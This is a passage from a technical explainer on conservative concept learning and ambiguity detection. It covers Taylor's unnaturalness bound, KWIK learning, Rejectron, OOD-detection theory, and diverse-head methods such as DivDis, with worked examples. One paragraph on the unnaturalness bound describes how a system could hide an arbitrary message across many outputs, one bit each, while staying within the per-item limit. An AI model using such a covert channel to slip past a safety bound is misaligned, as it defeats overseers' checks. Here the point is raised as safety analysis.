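Here $V$ is the share of all possible inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class. The function $g$ converts this share into a penalty, because the share itself would be too small to affect training. Turner leaves the choice of $g$ open.

That choice largely determines the result. In the number game, we can measure complexity in bits and penalise each rule by $w$ bits for every number it includes. All four rules fit the examples without error, so which one is selected depends only on $w$.

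| Penalty per number, $w$ | Rule with the lowest total |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 bits | All odd numbers |
| 0.15 to 1 bit | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 |
| 1 to 2.67 bits | Prime numbers from 3 to 19 |
| Above 2.67 bits | Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 |

The examples don't determine which value of $w$ to use. The size principle supplies a penalty, because multiplying a rule's probability by $(1/|h|)^n$ is the same as adding $n \log_2 |h|$ bits to its description. With four examples, the totals are 26.6, 22.7, 23.2 and 28.0 bits, in the order of the table. Turner's method avoids the sampling assumption behind this formula, but someone then has to choose how heavily to penalise volume.

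The penalty can also make a classifier misclassify some of its examples. If one cat photograph is very unlike the rest, extending the "cat" region to include it may add more to the loss than misclassifying it would. Turner considers this desirable, because further photographs of the same kind would increase the loss from misclassification until the region had to expand.

The volume is hard to measure because there are far too many possible images to check, and random ones are nearly all static, so sampling them reveals little about where the boundary lies. Turner considers using an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers, and measuring volume in that smaller space. But the autoencoder learns its compression from the training data, so using it assumes that the compressed form also represents unfamiliar images well. Turner worries that this may bring back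 the assumption the method was supposed to avoid, that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

### What counts as a small region?

The size of a concept depends on how we measure the space of cases, much as the simplicity of a rule depends on the language it is written in. In the number game, the upper limit of 100 was arbitrary. If the limit were 30, there would be only 15 odd numbers, and the examples would be much less of a coincidence if the category were "all odd numbers". With the same examples and prior weights, the probability that 21 belongs to the category would rise from 3.8% to 82.9%.

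Continuous quantities raise the same problem. Suppose a test for lead in water gives readings from 1 to 10,000 micrograms per litre, and a rule accepts readings up to 10. On an ordinary scale, the rule covers about 0.1% of the range. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, it covers a quarter. A penalty on volume would hardly affect the rule on the ordinary scale but could affect it greatly on the logarithmic one.

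A natural-looking measure gives strange results for burritos. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Jessica Taylor describes each burrito by the exact arrangement of its atoms. One contributor to the article's discussion considers all the arrangements that are closer to one training burrito than to any other. The great majority would be poisonous.

Taylor considers applying the size principle to these arrangements by looking for a simple set of good burritos and treating the training burritos as uniform random draws from it. She rejects this because real burritos are not uniform draws from any simple set, and because the method wrongly favours highly ordered burritos. A region of highly ordered burritos contains fewer arrangements of atoms, so including it adds less to the size of the set.

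Another contributor suggests making burritos that can be described simply to someone who knows good recipes. The reply is that most of the information in a burrito is about how its disordered molecules are arranged, so the simplest burritos would be small, cold and crystalline.

### Bits of unnaturalness

Taylor's own proposal compares how often a new process makes each thing with how often ordinary processes make it. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that an ordinary process produces burrito $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that the new one does. The number of bits of unnaturalness is

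$$u = \log_2 \max_x \frac{q(x)}{b(x)}.$$

If the new process makes some burritos eight times as often as kitchens do, and none more than eight times as often, then $u = 3$.

Taylor's example is an imaginary nanofactory that assembles food atom by atom but can print only some burritos. The system learns $b$, the natural distribution of burritos, from the training burritos and samples from it, keeping only those the factory can print. If these make up one eighth of the natural distribution, discarding the rest makes each of them eight times as likely, which is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, writes this quantity as $-\log P_b(B \in f)$, where $B$ is a random natural burrito and $f$ is the set the factory can print.

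If only one natural burrito in a million is printable, the result is about 20 bits, which is a warning that the printable burritos may have something odd in common. In the worst case, all the burritos the factory can print contain hostile microscopic machines, so it is certain to make one of these.

The measure provides a guarantee about harm. Let $c(x)$ be the harm done by burrito $x$, which can be zero but not negative. By the definition of $u$, no $q(x)$ is larger than $2^u b(x)$, so

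$$E_q[c] = \sum_x q(x)\,c(x) \le \sum_x 2^u\, b(x)\,c(x) = 2^u E_b[c].$$

The expected harm from the new process is therefore at most $2^u$ times the expected harm from the ordinary one. Suppose one ordinary burrito in ten million causes a disaster. With 3 bits of unnaturalness, at most 8 in ten million burritos from the new process cause one. With 20 bits, the limit is about one in ten, which is too high to be reassuring.

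The proof works for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, which is the measure's main attraction. The same reasoning underlies quantilisers, a proposed type of agent that chooses at random among the better ordinary actions.

The guarantee needs the largest ratio rather than an average. Suppose the new process copies the kitchens 99% of the time, but 1% of the time it makes a particular burrito that a kitchen would produce once in a trillion. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that averages the logarithm of the ratio, is only about 0.3 bits, while the logarithm of the largest ratio is about 33 bits. One commenter on Taylor's article makes the related point that a definition using the maximum seems harder to exploit.

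Unlike volume, the ratio does not depend on the scale. If we change from an ordinary scale to a logarithmic one, $q$ and $b$ change by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels. But the system still has to learn $b$ from a limited number of burritos, and what it learns depends on its assumptions.

Armstrong shows how this can go wrong with a set of example burritos that all have the same level of radioactivity. A system that learns from them rules out normal burritos because their radioactivity differs. It treats burritos containing metal as merely unusual, because the learned distribution allows for some of them. The system has no information showing that the examples' shared level of radioactivity was an accident of the sample.

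### What the guarantee leaves out

Taylor raises several problems with the measure. One is that a strict limit on unnaturalness would paralyse the system. Any new way of making burritos produces some that earlier methods would almost never have made, and the limit would rule out the harmless ones, which are the majority, along with the dangerous ones. Taylor has no clear solution, because the system would need a way to decide which departures from the ordinary are safe.

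If engineers add enough new kinds of burrito to the training set to double the variety, each old kind may become half as likely in the natural distribution. A process that makes only the old kinds then gains one bit of unnaturalness, even though the engineers wanted to permit more variation. Taylor thinks this is probably a minor problem and suggests raising the limit as the training set grows.

A deeper difficulty is that the small effects of making a single burrito could spread through history and eventually cause a catastrophe, or prevent one. For ordinary burritos, these expected harms and benefits are both enormous but roughly cancel. But a system able to predict them could use one bit of unnaturalness to remove every burrito with a good long-term effect, leaving only the harmful half. The expected harm would only double, as the guarantee allows, but no benefits would remain to balance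 it.

Taylor considers the effect of many burritos a bigger problem. If each has $u$ bits of unnaturalness and the process makes $n$ of them independently, the ratios multiply and the whole sequence has $nu$ bits, so 100 burritos with 3 bits each have 300 bits together. The guarantee fails for harms that depend on the combination of burritos. It still holds for harms that add up, such as separate cases of food poisoning, because the expected total is at most $2^u$ times the natural total.

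For example, suppose cooks fold half of all burritos to the left and half to the right. A system that chooses the fold adds only one bit to each burrito, but with a thousand burritos it can encode any thousand-bit message. Taylor has a similar concern that enough samples could reveal which burritos the factory can print, and that this set could itself contain a dangerous message. She suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that produced the set may be, but does not work out the details.

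### Rejecting unfamiliar cases

A classifier can use the same kind of ratio to decide when to abstain. *Ambiguity Detection* notes that Taylor also introduced a method for rejecting cases too far from the training distribution. The method compares $p(x)$, the probability of case $x$ in training, with $r(x)$, its predicted probability in use.

Suppose tests have shown that relying on the classifier has an expected cost of at most 1 on training cases. We want the expected cost of its answers in use to be at most $d$, without knowing which cases are costly. In the worst situation, all the cost falls on one kind of case, $x$. That cost could be as high as $1/p(x)$, since the average in training would still be 1. If the classifier answers such cases with probability $\pi(x)$, the expected cost in use is $\pi(x)\,r(x)/p(x)$. Keeping this at or below $d$ gives

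$$\pi(x) = \min\left(1,\; d\,\frac{p(x)}{r(x)}\right).$$

For the remaining cases, the classifier abstains and a person decides. If $d = 10$ and a kind of case makes up 0.1% of the training data but 5% of the cases in use, it is 50 times as common in use as in training, so the classifier answers only 20% of these cases. If the kind made up 2% of the training data instead, the classifier would answer all of them. The classifier never answers a kind of case that had no chance of appearing in training.

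This method still answers some unfamiliar cases at random, which makes sense for limiting the worst-case loss but looks strange otherwise. It also needs an accurate prediction of which cases will arrive. If every case carries a date, no new case matches any training case, so the classifier abstains almost every time. Someone has to decide that the date doesn't matter, and the ratio doesn't help them decide.

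A later paper on rejection, *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios* (Soen, Husain and colleagues, 2024), uses a different ratio. It starts with a trained classifier and looks for an "idealised" distribution of cases that is close to the real one but on which the classifier would do well. The method rejects a case when its probability under the idealised distribution, divided by its probability under the real one, is small. In one version, this ratio is proportional to $e^{-L(x)/\lambda}$, where $L(x)$ is the expected loss on case $x$ and $\lambda$ controls how close the two distributions stay.

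Suppose half of all cases have an expected loss of 0.1 and half have an expected loss of 0.5, with $\lambda = 0.2$. The ratios are then about 1.76 and 0.24, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects the harder half. With an ideal classifier, the method reproduces Chow's rule, the classic rule of rejecting a case when its expected loss is above a fixed level.

Soen and colleagues tested the method on six data sets, including versions with incorrect labels. The method addresses a different problem from Taylor's, because it finds cases where the classifier's estimated loss is high. If a classifier is confidently wrong about clear water containing lead, its estimated loss for that water is low, so the water would not be rejected.

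### Is conservatism a distinct property?

A heavy penalty on false positives, such as counting a wrong yes as 100 times worse than a wrong no, has no effect if it applies only to the training examples. At least one critic has argued that a conservative concept is just a simple classifier with such a penalty, but all four rules in the number game have zero false positives on the seven examples, so the penalty is zero for each of them. To prefer the narrower rules, a learner has to count possible false positives among unlabelled cases, and for that it needs probabilities or a measure of volume.

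The criticism is stronger once the learner has probabilities. If a wrong yes is penalised 20 times as heavily as a wrong no, the learner should answer yes only when the probability is above 95.2%. With the probabilities from the size principle, it would accept 7 and reject 9 and 21. Without the size principle, it would give 21 a probability of 98.1% and accept it despite the penalty. So the penalty can make a learner more careful only about cases it already considers doubtful.

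Taylor and colleagues are unsure what counts as a reasonable conservative concept. One option they mention is to include only the unambiguously positive cases. They also doubt whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, meaning a group with something real in common beyond matching our intuitions.

The formal versions can give different answers about a simple example, which is some reason for this doubt. Suppose one ordinary burrito in a thousand contains goat's cheese, and the training examples include several of these. Then a factory starts making only goat's cheese burritos. Each one falls well inside the learned concept, so neither the size principle nor the volume penalty counts against it. But goat's cheese is a thousand times as common in the factory's burritos as in ordinary ones, which is about 10 bits of unnaturalness.

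## How can a learner tell that its examples are ambiguous?

One way to make a concept conservative is to include only unambiguously positive cases, so the learner has to recognise which cases are ambiguous. Researchers call it inductive ambiguity when the examples suggest several plausible rules. The term comes from induction, which means inferring a general rule from particular cases.

### Finding the edge or finding another rule

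In the tank story, the photographs with tanks were dark and the ones without were bright. Suppose the dark ones score at most 30 on a brightness scale from 0 to 100, the bright ones score at least 70, and the learner uses brightness as its rule. The boundary could still go anywhere between 30 and 70, so the learner queries a person, which means it requests the label of a particular case.

The learner generates a patch of random pixels with a brightness of 50. The person doesn't know what the learner is testing, sees no tank and answers no. The learner then tries 40, 35, 32.5 and 31.25, and the answer is no each time. After five queries, it has placed the boundary between 30 and 31.25. Every answer was correct, but the learner is still using the wrong rule, based on brightness, with a more precise boundary.

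A photograph of a tank in sunshine would have exposed the mistake, but the learner had no reason to query its label, because "contains a tank" was not among its candidate rules. A person looking at the same photographs would probably see several things the labels could refer to, and ask which one was meant. A method can be very good at locating a boundary and still fail completely to detect that the examples suggest more than one basis for it.

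In active learning, the learner chooses its own queries. Taylor and colleagues describe an active learner as keeping a set of plausible rules and asking for labels that will eliminate some of them. This finds the ambiguity in the tank photographs only if the set contains both rules. In one variant, the learner can propose a rule and ask for a counterexample, which sometimes makes learning exponentially faster. A person told "dark pictures are tanks" could reply with a sunlit tank. But the person has to understand the proposed rule, which is difficult if it consists of millions of network parameters.

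### Answering only when every rule agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, defined a strict standard for learners that can abstain. In their framework, KWIK for short, a single wrong answer counts as a failure of the whole run. The learner may say "I don't know", but there must be a limit on how often it does so. For a finite class of rules and labels without errors, a simple procedure meets the standard:

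1. Start with a class of rules, $H$, that includes the correct one.
2. For each new case, work out the answer that each remaining rule gives.
3. If the answers are all the same, give that answer.
4. If they differ, abstain, get the correct label, and discard every rule that gave a different answer.

Here is the procedure on the four rules from the number game, when the correct rule is "prime numbers from 3 to 19".

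| New case | Answers of the remaining rules | Response | Rule discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | One yes, three no | Abstains; label is no | All odd numbers |
| 8 | Three no | No | None |
| 9 | One yes, two no | Abstains; label is no | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 |
| 7 | One yes, one no | Abstains; label is yes | Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 |
| 11 | One yes | Yes | None |

The learner never gives a wrong answer, because the correct rule is always among the rules that agree. When it abstains, at least two remaining rules disagree, so the label eliminates at least one of them. The learner starts with $|H|$ rules and always keeps the correct one, so

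$$\text{number of abstentions} \le |H| - 1.$$

With four rules the limit is three abstentions, and this order of cases reaches it. If 7 had come first and 9 second, two abstentions would have been enough, because the label for 9 would have eliminated two rules at once.

The proof does not depend on where the cases come from, so the limit holds even if an adversary chooses each one after seeing the learner's previous answers. Unlike the guarantee for short rules, which covered only new cases from the same source as the examples, this one also applies out of distribution. Li and colleagues wanted this property for agents whose actions affect which cases they meet.

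Their main example of the finite case is a bar where one regular customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With 10 regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups, and a learner that memorised the outcome for each group might abstain 1,024 times. But there are only $10 \times 9 = 90$ ways to choose the troublemaker and the peacemaker, so a learner that tracks which of these pairs are still possible abstains at most 89 times.

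The same idea can work with infinitely many candidate rules. In another of their examples, an agent travels along roads, and the cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features. The agent doesn't know the weights, but has found that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with features [1, 0, 0] costs 1. Infinitely many weights fit these two facts, but they all give a cost of 2 for a road with features [0, 1, 1], because those features are the difference between the first two sets. They give different costs for [0, 0, 1], so the agent abstains. Each abstention adds an example whose features are not a linear combination of earlier ones, and with three features this can happen at most three times.

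Li and colleagues compare this with an agent that picks one plausible set of weights. If it guesses that all three weights are 1, it estimates that three routes cost 14, 13 and 14. So it always takes the second route and never discovers that the first actually costs 12.

Random variation makes learning slower. To estimate a coin's probability of heads to within $\epsilon$, with at most a $\delta$ chance of being wrong, the learner has to see about $\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ tosses. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that is 185 tosses of a single coin, and the learner abstains on each one.

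### The cost of never being wrong

A limit of $|H| - 1$ abstentions is not much help when the class is large. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum give an extreme example in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, where each rule accepts exactly one string of $n$ bits. With 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 strings. A KWIK learner has to abstain on every new string until it finds the accepted string or only one string is left, so it may abstain 1,048,575 times. A learner that answered no to every new string would make at most one mistake, which would reveal the rule.

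Allowing a few mistakes therefore greatly reduces the number of abstentions. Suppose there are a million rules and the learner may make one mistake. When fewer than 1,000 rules disagree with the majority, it gives the majority's answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 rules, so it abstains at most 1,000 times before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 1,000 rules, so the ordinary procedure then abstains fewer than 1,000 more times. The total is below 2,000, compared with 999,999 for a learner that may make no mistakes.

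Sayedi and colleagues reduce this to about 1,414 by adjusting the threshold along the way, and with two mistakes the limit is 300. This is a good trade if the mistakes do little harm. But the learner makes them on cases where plausible rules disagree, which is where ambiguity sensitivity was supposed to prevent mistakes. Taylor and colleagues are interested in systems for which even one error could be very harmful.

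Computation is another obstacle, because the basic procedure has to check every remaining rule for every new case. This is impossible for the $2^{100}$ rules that a 100-bit description allows. When Taylor and colleagues reviewed the field in 2016, efficient KWIK methods were known only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. Some classes that look simple are also impractical to learn this way. For rules that require a particular combination of $n$ yes-or-no features, the number of abstentions may have to grow as fast as $2^{n/2}$.

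The most serious limitation is the assumption of realizability, which means that the correct rule is among those the learner considers. Suppose the person in the number game had in mind "odd numbers that are not multiples of 7". This fits all seven examples but is not one of our four rules. The rules give different labels for 7, so the learner abstains and is told that the label is no. That eliminates every rule except "only 3, 5, 13 and 19". The learner then confidently answers no to 9, 11, 15 and 17, and is wrong each time. Because only one rule remains, it never abstains again and never receives a label that would reveal the problem.

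Li and colleagues left open the case without realizability. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) proposed a version of KWIK learning in which the best available rule may be only approximately correct, and found that learning can become much slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels a person must provide may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when all the rules are linear. In the road example, where an exactly correct rule was available, that number grew only in proportion to the number of features.

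### Sets of labels and probabilities

Conformal prediction represents uncertainty by returning a set of labels. For example, we can take 99 labelled cases that the classifier was not trained on and give each correct label a strangeness score, such as one minus the probability the classifier assigned to it. For a new case, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than the 95th lowest of these 99 scores.

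The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's correct label is then equally likely to have any strangeness rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being in the set. If two labels are both plausible for many cases, the method usually has to return both to achieve this rate.

Taylor and colleagues object that exchangeability is only slightly weaker than assuming all cases are independent draws from one source. This matters in the tank example because none of the 99 test photographs contains a sunlit tank. A classifier that uses brightness gives a sunlit tank a very low probability of being a tank, and the mistake goes undetected, so the method returns "no tank" as the only label. The 95% is also an average over all cases. If sunlit tanks made up 2% of them, a system could get every sunlit tank wrong and still meet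 the target.

A Bayesian learner gives each possible rule a probability and averages the rules' answers, weighted by those probabilities. Taylor and colleagues note that such a learner could become uncertain about a sunlit tank if its model included a variable for how much light levels matter to the label. They think that including the right variables and updating the probabilities efficiently is quite difficult in practice.

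Having the right variable may not be enough, either. If "taken under cloud" takes 10 bits to describe and "contains a tank" takes 20, the simplicity prior makes the cloud rule 1,024 times as probable. Both rules fit the photographs, so the examples don't change this ratio. The Bayesian learner gives a sunlit tank about a 0.1% chance of being a positive case, so it is nearly certain that it is a negative case. A KWIK learner with the same two rules would abstain, because the rules disagree and it ignores their probabilities. That is safer here, but one far-fetched rule is enough to make it abstain.

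### Guarantees for arbitrary new cases

A KWIK learner gets a label whenever it abstains, but often nobody is available to provide one. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) asked what a learner can guarantee when it has labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled new cases that may come from anywhere. They call the problem PQ learning when the training examples come from one distribution, $P$, and the new cases from another, $Q$.

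The learner has to be able to abstain, since the training examples may contain no information about some of the new cases. It also needs to see the whole batch of new cases before deciding where to abstain. Otherwise, an adversary who finds one case that the classifier gets wrong can send thousands of copies of it. Each copy may look normal by itself, but a large cluster of them is suspicious.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier, $h$. It then looks for another rule in the same class that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many cases as possible in a batch of new cases. If the two disagree on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the batch, the algorithm rejects the cases where they disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining cases until no such rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the original batch. Methods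 that train several networks to disagree use a similar idea.

Suppose $h$ is "all odd numbers" and $\epsilon$ is 5%. If a batch of 100 numbers has ten odd numbers that are not among the examples, the rule "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" disagrees with $h$ on 10% of the batch, so Rejectron rejects all ten. If the batch has only four such numbers, Rejectron accepts them and labels each one "yes", because even if all four labels were wrong, the errors would be within the 5% limit.

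The errors stay within the limit because the correct rule fits all the training examples, so it is one of the rules the algorithm can find. If $h$ were wrong on accepted cases making up more than $\epsilon$ of the batch, the correct rule would disagree with $h$ on those cases, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Each round removes more than $\epsilon$ of the batch, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

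The guarantee for future cases depends on the VC dimension of the class, $d$, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. With $n$ labelled examples and $n$ unlabelled cases, let

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron accepts and mislabels at most $2\epsilon^*$ of the cases from $Q$, and rejects at most $\epsilon^*$ of the cases from $P$. For straight boundaries in nine features, $d$ is 10. With 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the limits are about 20% for errors and 10% for rejections. Ten million examples lower them to about 2.3% and 1.2%. This slow improvement is partly unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do better than a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$.

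The limit on rejections applies only to cases from $P$. If the new cases have nothing in common with the training examples, the learner may reject all of them. No useful limit on rejections could hold for every $Q$, because rejecting every case is sometimes right.

The team tested the idea on handwritten lower-case letters. They simulated an adversary who found a few letters that a trained classifier got wrong and made thousands of almost identical copies. SelectiveNet, a strong abstaining network of the time, had an error rate of 76.8% on this test set, because it learned where to abstain without using the new cases. Its error rate was only 0.8% when the unfamiliar cases were capital letters. A much simplified relative of Rejectron, which trained one model to tell old cases from new ones and rejected those that looked new, had low error and rejection rates in both tests. These are small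 experiments on an easy task, and the theory does not cover the simplified version.

Rejectron also depends on realizability. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a share $\eta$ of the cases in both distributions, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates are both below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% when $\eta$ is 2%. The theory further assumes that the correct label for each case stays the same. This would fail if, for example, a new law changed which images counted as illegal.

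Later work has mostly addressed running time. Rejectron needs a fast way to find the rule with the fewest errors, and for many classes no such method is known. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends efficient PQ learning to more classes when the training distribution has a known form. One of these classes is DNF formulas, which join several conditions with "or", such as "red and round, or green and long". If the training cases are uniformly random strings of $d$ bits and the formula has $s$ parts, the running time is about $d^{\log^2 s}$, ignoring constants. The exponent in the best earlier method grew roughly as $\sqrt{s}$.

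Their method looks for regions where new cases greatly outnumber training cases among those with the same predicted label, rejects these regions, and repeats. Taylor used a similar ratio to reject unfamiliar cases. The method also works without realizability, but the error limit then depends on the permitted rejection rate. Suppose the best rule for both distributions together is wrong on 0.1% of the cases in each, no rule does better on the training distribution, and the learner may reject 5% of training cases. The limit on accepted errors is then $0.1\% + (0.1\% + 0.1\%)/0.05 = 4.1\%$, plus a term that shrinks with more data. The progress so far is theoretical, because real photographs are nothing like uniformly random bits.

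*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) connects PQ learning to an apparently easier problem, in which the learner can only accept or reject a whole batch. Dividing the cases into regions and deciding separately for each lets the learner accept some cases and reject others. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which applies abstention to systems that imitate an expert's actions, concludes from earlier hardness results that any guarantee for arbitrary new data needs either assumptions about its structure or permission to abstain. Rejectron both abstains and assumes that the correct rule belongs to a limited class.

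### Is an unfamiliar case an ambiguous one?

In out-of-distribution detection, the learner only has to decide whether a new case came from a different source, which is different from noticing that candidate rules classify the case differently. In the number game, all four rules exclude a million, which is far from all the examples, but they classify 7 differently even though it lies between 5 and 13.

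Even this narrower task is impossible without assumptions. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) give a necessary condition for learning it and prove several impossibility theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, but they say that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, looked for assumptions that make the task possible. It isn't enough to assume that the familiar and foreign sources never produce the same case. Any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many pairs of sources, and an unseen case could belong to either source in some pair. No learner can succeed for all of these pairs, even with no limit on how many examples it can collect.

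The task becomes possible if the learner knows a minimum distance between familiar and foreign cases. The learner considers every pair of sources that could have produced its examples, and accepts a new case only if none of those pairs would make the case foreign. For example, if foreign water samples always differ from familiar ones by more than 5 micrograms of lead per litre, any sample within 5 micrograms of a training example must be familiar. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove positive results when one of the sources varies smoothly enough.

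They suggest that practical detectors may work because real data has convenient properties of this kind. That is plausible, but someone still has to know the minimum distance and choose a scale for it, which is as hard here as it was for measuring the size of a concept.

### Which rules count as plausible?

A reader's comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* gives a general reason why some possibilities have to be excluded. Two settings can have the same labelled cases but different correct answers for a new case, $x$. A learner receives the same information in both, so if it must never wrongly say yes, it can't say yes to $x$ in either. It can safely say yes only if something else rules out the setting where the correct answer is no.

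If the learner excludes no possible labelling, every new case is ambiguous. In the earlier example where any labelling of the remaining 23 numbers was possible, a KWIK learner would abstain on all of them. It would never give a wrong answer, but it would only repeat labels it had already been given.

The learner could consider only rules below a certain length, but the result depends on the limit. With the description lengths we assumed for the number game, a limit of 12 bits excludes only one of the four rules, the bare list. The learner then accepts 7 and abstains on 9 and 21, which seems sensible. A limit of 20 bits also admits every version of "all odd numbers" with one arbitrary exception, so the learner has to abstain on every unlabelled number up to 1,024. We could choose 12 because we already knew which rules we wanted to keep.

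A learner that asks a person about every ambiguity also needs to ask the most important questions first. Given examples of good and bad situations involving people, it might take a week to ask whether wind patterns matter and another to ask about altitude before asking whether the people need to have brains. A person can easily see that the last question matters most, but the examples don't contain that information.

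A learner also can't use description length to decide which added conditions are plausible enough to ask about. The condition about lead in drinking water and an arbitrary exception to "all odd numbers" each added 12 bits, so a learner that relied on length couldn't ask a person about lead without also asking about many pointless exceptions.

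## Can neural networks find the alternative rules that fit their data?

A KWIK learner compares the answers of all its remaining candidate rules, but nobody can list every rule that a network with millions of parameters could learn. Training several copies of the network doesn't solve this, because simplicity bias tends to make them all learn the same easy feature. Some researchers have instead trained networks to fit the same labels in different ways. Their methods usually need unlabelled cases like those the system will be used on.

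### Several heads on one network

Suppose every labelled photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. A classifier could use the animal or the background, and either rule would fit every label. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method called DivDis that looks for both rules and then uses further supervision to choose between them. It also needs unlabelled photographs that include some cows on sand and camels on grass.

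The network has a shared body, which extracts features from the picture, and several small output layers called heads, each of which gives its own label. The method has four steps:

1. Train every head to label the labelled photographs correctly.
2. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled photographs.
3. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads disagree most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
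4. Keep the head that gets the most of these right.

The second step uses mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. If $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled photographs that head $i$ labels $a$ and head $j$ labels $b$, the mutual information in bits is

$$I(f_i,f_j)=\sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 of each combination of animal and background. If one head uses the animal and the other uses the background, knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's, so the mutual information between their answers is zero. If both use the background, it is 1 bit.

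The mutual information penalty discourages a second head from also using the background and reversing its answers on the unlabelled photographs, because two heads that always give opposite answers also have a mutual information of 1 bit. Rewarding disagreement would be simpler, but it would allow this.

A head that called every unlabelled photograph a cow would have no mutual information with any other head. The method therefore has an optional third term, $R(f_i)$, that penalises a head when its overall proportion of each label is far from an expected proportion. The full loss is

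$$\sum_i \text{errors}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i),$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty.

Choosing a head takes few labels. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. With $N$ heads, the best one wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ if a person labels

$$m = \frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

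random cases. With two heads whose error rates are 10% and 50%, this is 55 labels for 95% confidence. With 20 heads and the same gap between the best two, it is 84. Labelling the cases with the most disagreement is more efficient, and in one of the experiments a single label was enough.

### How well it separates two features

Lee and colleagues tested the method on data sets in which two features always agreed in the labelled examples. In Waterbirds, for example, they kept only the pictures of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The table gives accuracy on the group of test cases where each classifier did worst, such as waterbirds on land.

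| Data set | Features that always agree in the labelled data | Guessing | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | 50% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| CelebA (faces) | Open mouth and lipstick | 50% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | Contradiction and words such as "never" | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

The 16 extra labels DivDis had in these tests do not explain the difference. On the bird and face data, DivDis did better with four extra labels than two other methods that used 128 to adjust an ordinary network. Training two networks independently and then using labels to choose between them gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so the gain depends on making the heads differ.

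DivDis also worked on the stacked digits and vehicles that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias. When the digit and vehicle no longer matched, it labelled the vehicle correctly more than 75% of the time, while the other methods did no better than guessing.

The method has less of an advantage when the labelled data already contain some exceptions. On the usual version of CelebA, its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. The best rival reached 81.1% when the researchers could tune it using group labels, but only 40.6% when they couldn't.

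### Other ways to make networks differ

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method, D-BAT, that trains separate networks in turn. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled cases from elsewhere. If the networks give a case probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being positive, the penalty for agreement is

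$$-\ln\big(p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2\big).$$

When both probabilities are 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network's probability drops to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20. D-BAT trains the networks one after the other because training both at once proved unstable.

The justification is much the same as for Rejectron, with the second network serving as the rule that disagrees most with the first. Averaging the two networks' answers gives an uncertain result wherever they disagree, which a system could use as a signal to abstain.

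D-BAT rewards the second network simply for disagreeing with the first, which DivDis was designed to avoid. The second network could lower its penalty by misclassifying an ordinary photograph of a cow on grass, and only having to fit similar labelled photographs discourages this.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues make the networks respond to different parts of the input. A network's input gradient lists, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If one network uses only the top half of a picture and another only the bottom half, their gradients are at right angles. The method penalises the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is zero at a right angle and one when they point the same way.

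By itself, this penalty mostly produced networks that relied on different isolated pixels. Such networks can satisfy the penalty and still agree with each other on every real photograph. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for responding to changes that don't occur in natural pictures. They estimated which changes occur by training an autoencoder or a simpler compression method on unlabelled images.

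They tested this on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label in training: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. An ordinary network used only the handwritten digit. With the first penalty alone, it took far more than 32 networks to find anything else, but with both penalties, four networks were enough to find all four features. After further training that focused networks on selected pixels, average accuracy across the four features was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% from training on each feature directly.

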